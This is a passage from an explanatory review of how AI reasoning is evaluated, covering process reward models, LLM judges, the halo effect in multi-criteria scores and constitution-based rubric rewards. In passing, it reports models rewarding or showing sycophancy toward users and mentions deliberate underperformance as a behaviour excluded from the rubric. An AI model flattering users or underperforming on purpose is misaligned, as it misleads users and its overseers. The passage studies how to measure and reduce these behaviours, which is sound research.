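In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI created PRM800K, the first very large set of such labels. It has about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition maths problems. To make the steps easy to separate, the researchers first trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on a new line. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, but with far fewer labels and easier problems.

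Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Under their instructions, a step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. A positive label therefore requires both validity and utility. Maya's first step would be positive, and the remark about £10 notes would at best be neutral. The researchers could decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad.

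The researchers deliberately chose mostly wrong solutions. They repeatedly retrained their reward model and picked solutions that it scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each of these had to contain a mistake the model had missed. Only 14.2% of the solutions reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. For nearly all of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This saved time and made the comparison with final-answer labels fairer, since the step labels added only the location of the first mistake.

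The researchers tested the reward model by having it choose among 1,860 sampled solutions to each of 500 problems. It chose one with the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for picking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. The smaller models trained on step labels again did better than those trained on final answers.

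### Labels from sampled continuations

Labels like these are expensive because each one needs a person who can follow the maths. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated labels by sampling instead. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it N times and checked each final answer against the known correct one. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any did and 0 otherwise.

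Suppose that a model continues Maya's solution eight times from each step, with these results:

| Solution cut off after | Continuations that reach £11.30 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notebooks cost £7.20. | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A £20 note is worth two £10 notes. | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Subtract £8.70 from £20. | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1 |
| £20 − £8.70 = £12.30. | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 1 |

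The irrelevant remark gets full marks because it doesn't stop the model from solving the problem. The unexplained total scores well for the same reason. Even the wrong subtraction gets a hard label of 1, because the model corrected the mistake in one continuation. These labels estimate a step's utility in the sense of the chance of success after it, not whether the step is valid or contributes anything.

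Sampling more continuations makes the hard label more likely to mark a bad step as good. If a continuation from a bad step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, or 34% for four continuations and 57% for eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared hard labels with their own manual labels for 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With their largest model, agreement reached 86% with four continuations and then declined. Soft labels kept getting closer to the manual ones, but reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

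Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of labels by training the same model on each. They tested the results on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that every step is correct. The F1 score is a kind of average of the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error and the share of correct solutions that it accepts, and it stays low if either share is low.

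| Source of labels | Training solutions | F1, grade-school problems | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 |

Sampling gave the best result on the easy problems and by far the worst on the hard ones. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on sampled labels accepted only 41% of the sound solutions and found the first error in 13% of the flawed ones. This is probably because a model often fails to reach the right answer on a hard problem even from a correct step, so sampling marks that step as wrong because of a later mistake. PRM800K led despite being the smallest dataset and containing no olympiad problems from this test.

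The order reversed when the reward models picked one of eight solutions. The one trained on sampled labels averaged 65.9% correct answers, against 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human ones. These differences are small, and all three models did slightly worse than picking the most common answer (66.2%). But the order is plausible, because this test and the sampled labels are both based only on final answers.

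Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which sampling and an LLM judge put the first error in the same place. This removed about 60% of the data. A reward model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the sampled labels. Hard labels also worked better than soft ones after this filtering, perhaps because it had removed much of the noise.

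### What an LLM judge should see

An LLM judge needs no training on step labels, only a prompt that defines the aspects. Lee and Hockenmaier describe three common versions of the task. The judge can give one verdict on the whole trace, find the first wrong step in it, or judge a single step from the question and the steps before it.

Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* for judging one step at a time. Their method, causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), scores step k on a given aspect using only the question and steps 1 to k − 1. Suppose that Maya's solution had explained the £8.70 only in its last line. A judge who had the whole solution could use that line to justify the step that first used the number, while a judge who had only the earlier steps would see that the number had not been explained. Do and colleagues call the influence of later steps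 on the judge hindsight bias. Scoring without the later steps also matches how a model writes, since it produces its steps in order and can't see the ones to come.

They define two aspects, relevance and coherence, which are both broader than the survey's categories. A step is relevant if it is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution, so relevance combines groundedness with utility. A step is coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it, so coherence includes part of validity. The remark about £10 notes would not be relevant, and the unexplained total would not be coherent.

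Do and colleagues tested the method on 100 solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 solutions to harder problems from MATH. Half the solutions in each set were flawed. They recruited six experts in mathematics education, and three experts judged whether each step was relevant and whether it was coherent. The source datasets already had labels for correctness. Afterwards, five of the six experts said that scoring relevance and coherence separately from correctness gave meaningful insight, and the sixth was neutral.

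Seven language models then served as judges, both under CaSE and with access to the whole trace. The researchers measured agreement with the labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and failures, so a judge can't do well merely by passing everything. Averaged over relevance, coherence and correctness, four of the judges scored as follows:

| Judge | GSM8K, whole trace | GSM8K, CaSE | MATH, whole trace | MATH, CaSE |
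|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.480 | 0.612 | 0.442 | 0.644 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.715 | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.766 | 0.732 | 0.742 |

CaSE helped the smallest judge most, while both 32B models did slightly worse with it on the MATH problems. Counting only relevance and coherence, across seven judges and two datasets, judges scored higher with CaSE in 22 of 28 comparisons, the same in one and lower in five. Some of the gains were tiny, and one of the clearer drops was in Qwen2.5-32B's coherence score on MATH, which fell from 0.700 to 0.681.

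The average gain was about 0.03 for relevance and coherence, and about 0.09 for correctness. The small gain for coherence slightly weakens the argument about hindsight, which should apply most to coherence. Some of the improvement may also come from the judge having less text to keep track of when it receives one step at a time. With only 100 solutions per dataset, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The results support CaSE for small judges, but for large ones the choice of method hardly matters when scoring relevance and coherence.

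Do and colleagues also examined whether relevance and coherence matter for reaching the right answer, using GSM8K solutions with at least one invalid step. Solutions whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the correct answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the rest. A solution can follow a sensible plan despite an invalid step, and that step may not affect the result. But there were only about 50 of these flawed solutions. If they were split evenly between the two groups, that would be about 13 correct answers out of 25 compared with 6 out of 25. Easier problems may also have produced both tidier solutions and more correct answers. Do and colleagues then used CaSE to choose training data, which is a separate test of its value.

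### Traces that correct themselves

Labelling steps only up to the first error makes sense if everything after it depends on the mistake. In a trace that corrects itself, much of the good reasoning may come after the first bad step. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge label the later steps too. They distinguish error propagation, where a step builds on an earlier mistake, from error cessation, where the model stops relying on that mistake. They collected 1.7 million training samples this way.

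Self-correction also distorts labels from sampling, because a continuation can correct a wrong step and reach the right answer, as the single lucky continuation from Maya's wrong subtraction did. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question. If one did, its success no longer counts in the step's favour, so the wrong subtraction would get a hard label of 0.

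The main method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assumes that one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong, which no longer holds if a later step can repair the damage. For reasoning that allows such repairs, the paper suggests tracking what the model currently relies on in a graph that links each result to the results it came from. The model can add, change or delete results as it goes, and the graph contains an error only while a false or unsupported result remains in it. This would separate whether a step was wrong from whether the mistake survived, but the proposal is only a sketch so far.

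Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, instead label what each step does in the trace. An LLM judge first divides the trace, with instructions to keep every repetition, hesitation and check as a separate step. It then gives each step the first label in this list that applies:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reversion | The model needlessly doubts or abandons a step that was correct. |
| Error | The step contains a mistake that the model does not explicitly correct. |
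| Redundant | The step is correct but repeats something already established. |
| Mechanical | The step is correct and new, but only carries out a calculation. |
| Useful | Anything else, such as choosing a strategy or applying a theorem. |

The judge sees the entire trace and the correct answer, whereas CaSE shows the judge only the steps before the one being scored. The judge needs the full trace because, with only the earlier steps, it could recognise a good correction but couldn't know, when scoring a mistake, that a correction would follow.

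No label fits a step that is true but irrelevant, like the remark about £10 notes. Read literally, the rules also label a mistake as useful if the model later corrects it, because a corrected mistake doesn't count as an error and no other label applies. Elsewhere, the same paper defines an error as any invalid reasoning, even in a trace that ends with the right answer, so a judge could reasonably follow either definition.

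Liu and colleagues checked the judge on about 1,250 steps from 50 traces. Two experts with doctoral-level training marked each step as useful or not, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79. The judge agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of 0.75. The experts received traces that the judge had already divided into steps, so the study didn't test the division. The experts also didn't distinguish among the four other labels.

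The labels also help set the reward during training. A wrong answer earns zero. For a correct answer, the reward rises with the share of useful steps and falls with the shares of the other four labels, most steeply for errors. To test whether the step labels helped, the researchers trained another model with a judge that gave each correct trace one overall score. That model averaged 64.0% accuracy on four science and maths tests, compared with 66.4% for the model trained with step labels, and its traces were 25% longer. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so the difference in accuracy is less convincing than the difference in length.

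## Do the separate scores measure different things?

A judge that gives an explanation three marks doesn't necessarily provide three pieces of information. Suppose that an LLM judge marks five explanations on the qualities from the spoon table:

| Explanation | Follows from earlier steps | Clear | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

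Anyone who knows the mark in the first column can guess the mark for clarity to within a point. Truth is harder to guess, because D is mostly true but badly argued, while A argues well from doubtful premises. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two columns agree on the order. It ranks the n explanations on each quality, takes the difference d between each explanation's two ranks, and gives

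ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Only A and B swap places between the first two columns, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Between the first column and truth, Σd² is 10 and ρ is 0.5. Because the first two columns give nearly the same order, the table holds closer to two pieces of information than three.

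### Four marks from one judge

*Filtered Reasoning Score* reports the same pattern in real traces. GPT-4o-mini received a question, its correct answer, a model's trace and a rubric. In a single reply, it scored the trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (here, internal consistency), coherence, utility and factuality (close to groundedness). Across 54 combinations of nine open models and six benchmarks, the first three aspects correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, while factuality correlated with each at only 0.35 to 0.61. The researchers conclude that the four aspects form two groups, logical quality and grounding.

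They nevertheless average all four with equal weights, after rescaling each mark s to run from 0 to 1:

reasoning score = ¼ Σ (s − 1)/4.

If the three logical marks always equal L and the factuality mark is F, the average mark is (3L + F)/4, so a one-point gain in logic raises the average as much as a three-point gain in factuality. One of the models, Phi-4-Reasoning, sometimes found the right answer and then kept repeating itself. Such a trace got 2 for each logical aspect and 5 for factuality, because everything in it agreed with the question. Its reasoning score is 0.44. A trace that reasoned well from an invented fact, with 5 for each logical aspect and 2 for factuality, would get 0.81. If the three logical marks counted as one, both traces would get 0.63.

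The imbalance remains when the three logical scores are similar rather than identical. If they correlated at 0.95 with each other and 0.5 with factuality, and all four scores had equal spread, the average would correlate at about 0.95 with each logical score and 0.70 with factuality. In the paper's data, ranking by faithfulness alone had a correlation of 0.994 with the full ranking, compared with 0.861 for factuality alone.

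The score in the paper's title is the average reasoning score over a sample from the most confident tenth of a model's traces. Each model wrote 16 traces per problem. The researchers measured confidence by the average probability of the least likely tenth of the tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. On a set of competition maths problems, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.0 out of 100 and Qwen2.5-Math scored 77.5, although both had an accuracy of 63.6%.

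That difference is evidence that reasoning scores measure something that accuracy doesn't. But faithfulness alone would probably have separated the two models almost as well, so the difference doesn't show that four marks measure more than one or two would. Some of the difference may also come from accuracy. The 63.6% is based on one answer per problem, whereas the score is based on the confident traces, and across all six benchmarks those were right 77.1% of the time for the DeepSeek model and 49.8% for Qwen2.5-Math. A comparison with Phi-4-Reasoning is more convincing. Its confident traces were right slightly more often than the DeepSeek model's, at 79.3%, yet its reasoning score averaged 69.7, compared with 88.5 for the DeepSeek model.

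The researchers also checked the judge against people. Ten annotators each marked 50 traces on the same four aspects, without seeing the judge's marks. The judge was within one point of the annotator for 78% of the 2,000 marks, and the two sets of marks correlated at 0.73. GPT-4o came within one point of the judge 82% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 75% of the time. Two raters who picked marks at random would come within one point of each other 52% of the time, so the correlation is stronger evidence than these agreement rates that the judge can tell good traces from bad ones. But the correlation pools all four aspects, so a judge that gave each trace one overall mark and repeated it for all four could also do fairly well.

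### Halo effect or real overlap

One of the two main explanations for a high correlation between columns is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects marks that should be separate. GPT-4o-mini might have rated a trace as poor overall and marked it down on everything. Because it was given the correct answer, a wrong final answer could have lowered all four marks.

The other explanation is that the qualities really occur together. In one trace, a model had to find the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It first got 4, then got 12, wrote that it was confused, and repeated the calculation several times. The judge gave the trace 2 on all four aspects, and each mark is defensible because the trace contradicts itself, repeats work, jumps around and lists the factors wrongly. The rubric's definitions also overlap. A trace loses marks for faithfulness if it makes an unjustified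 leap, and for coherence if it lacks connecting logic, which is nearly the same fault.

If the correlation comes from a halo effect, a better judging procedure could recover information that the separate scores should contain. If the qualities really do coincide, the scores are accurate and the extra ones are redundant on these problems, though they might not be on others. The paper gives graduate-level science as an example of where the qualities could differ, because a trace there can reason consistently from a fact that the model made up.

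The low correlations for factuality also need to be interpreted carefully. The benchmarks are mostly arithmetic, and the researchers say grounding errors are rare on them. If nearly every trace gets a high factuality score, the scores vary little, which tends to weaken their correlation with other scores. Factuality might correlate more strongly with logic on problems that models misread more often.

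### Measuring halo in essay marks

Psychologists and exam boards have studied halo in human raters for a century, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies their methods to language models. The study uses student essays rather than explanations or reasoning traces, but its method is useful here because it tries to remove the part of the correlation between scores that comes from the essays themselves. Sunkavalli also pre-registered the main analyses, fixing the hypotheses and tests before data collection began.

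Twelve LLM judges marked 977 essays on five competencies. The essays were practice for a Brazilian school-leaving exam. A statistical model predicted each mark from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the mark given minus the mark predicted. If the model predicts 3 for grammar and 4 for argument, and a judge gives 4 and 5, both residuals are +1. A judge's residuals for two competencies correlate if they tend to be positive together on some essays and negative together on others. That correlation can't be due to good essays being good at everything, because the prediction already allows for overall quality.

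Raw correlations would have been misleading. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges, but trained people marking a set of English essays had raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74. The residual correlations were lower, and how the judges compared with people depended on the comparison:

| Comparison | LLM judges | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: judges on the Brazilian essays, people on two sets of English essays | mean 0.26, range 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
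| Follow-up: everyone on the first English set | median 0.19, range 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Follow-up: everyone on the second English set | median 0.37, range 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the planned comparison, the judges seemed to show more halo than people. Sunkavalli then had judges mark the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed. On either set, no judge showed more halo than whichever of the two human raters showed more. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the follow-up was not pre-registered and came after the first result was known.

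The people's marks in the table were the same in both comparisons, but their residual correlations rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 once the statistical model included the judges. This is probably because there were many judges, so they dominated the estimate of each essay's quality. A person who liked an essay more than the judges did would then have positive residuals on every trait, which would look like halo even if the person had considered each trait separately. Residual correlation removes the quality that raters agree on, but it doesn't distinguish a careless general impression from a considered disagreement about the whole essay. Comparing residual correlations between studies that used different raters or texts is also meaningless.

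The values of 0.90 to 0.98 in *Filtered Reasoning Score* therefore don't show how much halo there is. A similar audit would need several raters to mark the same traces, and its result would still depend on who the other raters were.

### Criteria that collapse into one

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found correlations nearly as high in judgements of chatbot answers. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests that people sent to chatbots. Four LLM judges compared each answer with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria, with the example that completeness is irrelevant to correctness. Scores on most pairs of criteria still correlated above 0.93.

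The researchers call this factor collapse, since five criteria behave like one factor. They may have contributed to it by telling the judges in the prompt that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. The choice of models probably contributed too, since they ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. An answer from OPT-125M is likely to be less correct, less complete and worse written than one from GPT-4, so even a perfect judge would give scores that rise and fall together.

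The overall verdict wasn't just the same judgement again, even though the columns were nearly identical. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict each overall verdict from the five criterion scores, allowing for curved relationships and interactions. The scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71% unexplained when the judge reasoned first and around 90% when it didn't. A developer who read only the criterion scores would have a poor idea of what those verdicts rewarded.

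The judges may still have followed the rubric. Their instructions were to decide how much each criterion mattered for each request, whereas the regression applied the same formula to every request. If a judge sensibly gave more weight to correctness for a maths question and to style for a poem, the regression would leave some of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. Such differences in weighting seem unlikely to account for 90% of the variation, though.

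The mismatch disappeared when the researchers converted the verdicts into leaderboard ratings; the criteria explained 99.8% of those ratings. Combining hundreds of verdicts hides mismatches in individual verdicts. The correlations in *Filtered Reasoning Score* are calculated across combinations of models and benchmarks, so they may also overstate how closely the aspects agree on any one trace.

Scores on separate criteria don't always collapse into one. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, two LLM judges marked summaries on four criteria. The researchers treated each pair of criteria as two raters and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between them, so a low alpha means the criteria are distinct. The judges averaged 0.10 and 0.06, close to the experts' figure, while the crowdworkers came close to scoring a single quality four times. These alphas aren't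 comparable with the correlations above, because alpha also falls when one criterion gets higher marks than another. The judges kept the criteria about as distinct as the experts did but grouped them differently, so their scores may not have separated the qualities the experts had in mind.

### One aspect per call

Asking for each mark in a separate call might stop a general impression from spreading from one mark to the next. Sunkavalli tested this with six cheap judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is the most direct evidence that some of the correlation comes from how the marks are requested, though the test was small and exploratory. Some halo could easily remain, because the judge still reads the whole essay in every call and can form the same impression each time.

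Scoring each criterion in a separate call has less effect on agreement with people. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) had language models mark academic essays by graduate students writing in a second language. The models' marks on nine criteria tended to agree better with human marks when each criterion was scored separately, but the overall difference was limited. When Feuer and colleagues reran three of their own criteria in isolation, the scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They take this as a sign that scoring everything at once didn't cause the collapse.

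The newest comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), tests whether cheap classifiers could replace LLM judges. It compares three judges on about 5,000 criterion-level judgements that people had also made, on work ranging from chemistry answers to learner essays. The judges scored one criterion per call in one set of runs and the whole rubric at once in another. The main conclusions, which concern accuracy, cost and shared mistakes, were the same both ways, but they don't show whether separate calls made the scores for different criteria more distinct. Rao and Callison-Burch still treat separate calls as the primary method because of research on the halo effect, which they trace to a 1920 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Separate calls multiply the number of requests, but they report that the cost rises much less.

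Separate calls seem worthwhile when someone will read the individual scores to find out what is wrong with an explanation. If the only aim is to rank models, existing tests suggest that one call works about as well.

### Whether one evaluator can judge several aspects

Scores for different aspects may be redundant if they are correlated. A separate question is whether an evaluator that judges one aspect well also judges another well. Lee and Hockenmaier call this transfer and examine it by comparing evaluators' published results on pairs of aspects. They correlate the evaluators' accuracies, not the explanations' scores, and an evaluator could be equally accurate on two unrelated aspects.

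Transfer was weakest between groundedness and validity. The evidence is from REVEAL, a dataset of 1,002 model answers containing 3,360 steps, described in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024). The annotators checked facts and logic in two independent tasks because the researchers thought the two ways of thinking could interfere with each other. In the logic task, the annotators assumed every stated fact was true, so a conclusion drawn correctly from a false premise, like the last step of the second spoon explanation, would pass.

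Evaluators that did well on facts in REVEAL didn't reliably do well on logic. The clearest case is the sentence-pair classifier, which judged groundedness accurately but did worse on validity. This fits the scores from GPT-4o-mini, where grounding also differed from the logical aspects, but the comparison covers only a few evaluators. The labels are also uncertain, because agreement among annotators was moderate, with an alpha of 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. The researchers set aside the 18% of answers on which annotators disagreed most.

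Validity and coherence transferred much better. Here Lee and Hockenmaier used results from Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, who took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert particular kinds of error. One test is whether an evaluator notices that a step contradicts another step, which stands for validity. Another is whether it notices that a necessary premise is missing, which stands for coherence. These are some of the results, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

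| Evaluator | Contradictory step | Missing premise | Redundant step |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.0 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 71.1 | 60.3 | 50.4 |
| Math-Shepherd (process reward model) | 44.5 | 47.2 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (prompted as a judge) | 68.5 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B (prompted as a judge) | 71.6 | 47.4 | 55.3 |

Across the 14 process reward models that Song and colleagues tested, scores for finding contradictions and for finding missing premises correlate at about 0.93. Across seven open language models prompted as judges, the correlation is only about 0.56. Qwen2.5-Math-72B lowers it because it was among the best at finding contradictions and among the worst at finding missing premises. The strong correlation may therefore hold mainly for models trained to score steps. It may also reflect general ability, because a stronger reward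 model would probably do better on both tests even if they required different skills.

The result for validity and utility falls in between. Lee and Hockenmaier compared how well evaluators found the first error in a solution with how well they picked solutions with correct answers, and reported an R² of 0.69, a correlation of about 0.83. It isn't higher partly because the reward models trained on sampled continuations picked solutions well but were poor at finding errors.

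Lee and Hockenmaier warn that two aspects can be highly correlated without being duplicates, because their definitions still differ. Redundant steps show the practical risk of treating two aspects as one, because they are usually valid but fail on utility. The 72B reward model was the best of the 14 overall, yet it scored only 50.4 on redundancy, nearly 30 points below people. A developer who relied on its one score per step would learn very little about redundancy, though a fair amount about contradictions.

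## What does a breakdown of scores let people understand or change?

Researchers often call separate scores interpretable, but they use the word for at least three different claims. They may mean that a person can see which qualities a reward favours, find the fault in a particular explanation, or change one priority and predict how the trained model will behave. Any of these can be true without the others. A developer may know that truth counts twice as much as clarity but not which sentence about the spoons is false. A reader with a mark for each step can find that sentence, even without knowing how the marks affect training. Neither person can tell from this information whether a higher weight on truth would make the model more truthful or just more cautious.

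### A reward with 89 weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested whether people can see and change what a reward favours. They started from Anthropic's published constitution, a long document about how its Claude models should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into a rubric of 329 items, each with a definition, a scale, grading notes and the passage it came from. About 60% of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful. The items apply to whole responses, not to steps, so the study can't show whether a breakdown helps anyone find where a reasoning trace goes wrong.

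Each item has to describe one behaviour, and a higher score has to mean more of it. The researchers therefore replaced an early item for political balance with separate items for how fully a response argues the liberal side and how fully it argues the conservative side. A single scale for balance could give the same score to a response that argues both sides well and to one that argues neither. They also left out behaviours that a grader can't observe. For example, they excluded deliberate underperformance because a single response doesn't show how well the model could have done.

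Many items rarely came up in the experiments, so the researchers used only the 89 that varied enough between responses or that they planned to adjust. The reward is a weighted sum,

r = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₈₉s₈₉,

where each s is a response's score on one item and each β is that item's weight.

To find starting weights, they gave a model the constitution and several responses to the same prompt. The model picked the best response, then the best of those left, and so on until it had ranked them all. They then chose the weights that best predicted these rankings, assuming that the chance of picking a response is proportional to eʳ, where r is its reward. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model should pick the first 67% of the time, and then the second over the third 73% of the time.

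They did this with three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded the items, ranked the responses and later went through the training itself. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the rewards from Gemma and Qwen ranked responses similarly to existing reward models. GPT-OSS's reward agreed less with those models, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was also lower on the other tasks.

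Gemma's weight for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was positive, even though Claude should avoid it according to the constitution. Qwen's weight was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. An ordinary reward model could have the same preference as Gemma without anyone noticing, because its single score doesn't show how it weighs sycophancy.

So the people who built the rubric could see something important in the weights. It's less clear whether anyone else could, since the researchers didn't ask outside readers to predict what the reward would favour. Single weights can also mislead when items overlap. If two items always get the same score, weights of 3 and −1 produce the same rewards as weights of 1 and 1, but someone who saw only the first pair would conclude that the reward penalises the second quality. Gaebler and colleagues got similar results with a version in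 which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. This constraint rules out weights of 3 and −1 but still allows 2 and 0.

### Changing a priority

To change a priority, the researchers adjusted a few weights and recalculated the reward for a fixed pool of responses. For each setting, they trained a separate copy of the model to imitate the highest-scoring response to each prompt, then tested it on new prompts.

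In the political experiment, the researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. The test questions covered 25 contested topics in US politics, and another language model judged whether liberals or conservatives would prefer each response. All three models moved to the right as the weights changed, and they also did so on seven topics that the training data left out, including guns and abortion. The most liberal and most conservative copies were about as far apart as the existing models the researchers tested for comparison.

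In the next experiment, the researchers raised the weights on four items for helpfulness, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult. The models became more helpful but also more harmful, even though the weights on the harm items hadn't changed. The choice of prompts helps explain this, because the researchers had kept only those for which the more helpful of two responses was also the less safe one. Developers could use the weights to choose a balance between helpfulness and safety, but not to avoid the trade-off.

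Varying both sets of weights together had some side effects. Political weights had little effect on harmfulness. Raising the helpfulness weights mostly kept the copies in the same political order but moved some to the left, especially copies of Gemma that the researchers had pushed hard to the right. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following stayed fairly stable across settings, though some trained copies did worse than the original models.

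This is good evidence that changing one priority can have a predictable effect, but the set-up may have made control easier than it would be elsewhere. The researchers made sure the pool included responses that differed on the behaviours they wanted to adjust. For political questions, for example, they asked for a strong argument for one side and a weak one for the other, so there was always a suitable response to select under the new weights. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses and may find unexpected ways to score well. Gaebler and colleagues say that their results leave open whether changing the weights would work as predictably there. They also adjusted only eight of the 89 weights by hand, and trained one copy of the model per setting.

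### Correcting biased preferences

The researchers used the same method to reduce sycophancy. A model rated a poem or a maths solution out of 5 after a user said they liked it, then rated it again after the user said they disliked it. The average difference between the two ratings measures how far the user's opinion sways the model. Penalising sycophancy in the reward shrank this difference substantially in all three models, including on written arguments, which weren't in the training data. Some difference remained even with the strongest penalty, partly because the graders made mistakes. The researchers also penalised the opposite fault, in which a model disagrees with the user just to seem independent.

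In the last experiment, on gender bias, models recommended one of two jobs to a person, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. The researchers altered the preference data so that a growing share of the choices followed the stereotype. Ordinary reward models learned the bias, and so did the models trained with them, whose film recommendations also became more stereotyped. Models trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none for which gender benefits, so its weights could not directly express the stereotype.

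The comparison wasn't quite equal, though. The researchers fitted the rubric's weights to 200 altered choices together with unaltered rankings from the other experiments, which may have helped keep the weights stable. They trained the ordinary reward models only on 400 altered choices. The rubric's fixed list also prevents the reward from learning good qualities that aren't on it, just as it keeps out unlisted biases.

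### What people do with the scores

None of these experiments tested how well people understand a breakdown. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), but the breakdown came from a program that plays a simple strategy game, not from a language model. At each turn, the program predicted six kinds of future reward for every possible attack, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or a penalty for damaging a friendly one. It added up the six numbers and chose the attack with the highest total. The 124 participants had no background in AI. Some saw the six numbers as bars, some saw maps of which objects had most influenced the predictions, and others saw both or neither.

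The participants watched 14 decisions and then described how the program worked. Those who had seen the bars gave better descriptions on average than those who hadn't, but only the group with both bars and maps did significantly better than the group with neither. The bars also helped some people notice a bug: the program predicted large penalties for attacking friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight of the roughly 60 people who had seen the bars pointed this out, and nobody else did.

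The bars didn't reliably help people predict the program's next move. At three of the decisions, people with both bars and maps made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. Some people with both found the amount of information confusing, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The program chose by adding up the six numbers shown in the bars, so anyone who looked at them saw the actual basis for the decision. An LLM judge, by contrast, scores an explanation that another model wrote, and those scores may have nothing to do with how that model reached its answer.

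In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested scores for explanations. Participants read a question about a photograph they couldn't see, as a blind user might, along with a model's answer and explanation, and then decided whether the answer was correct. Some also saw one or both of two scores. Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the photograph that a second model confirms. The researchers call this being faithful to the image, which is a kind of groundedness and doesn't measure how the model reached its answer. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives.

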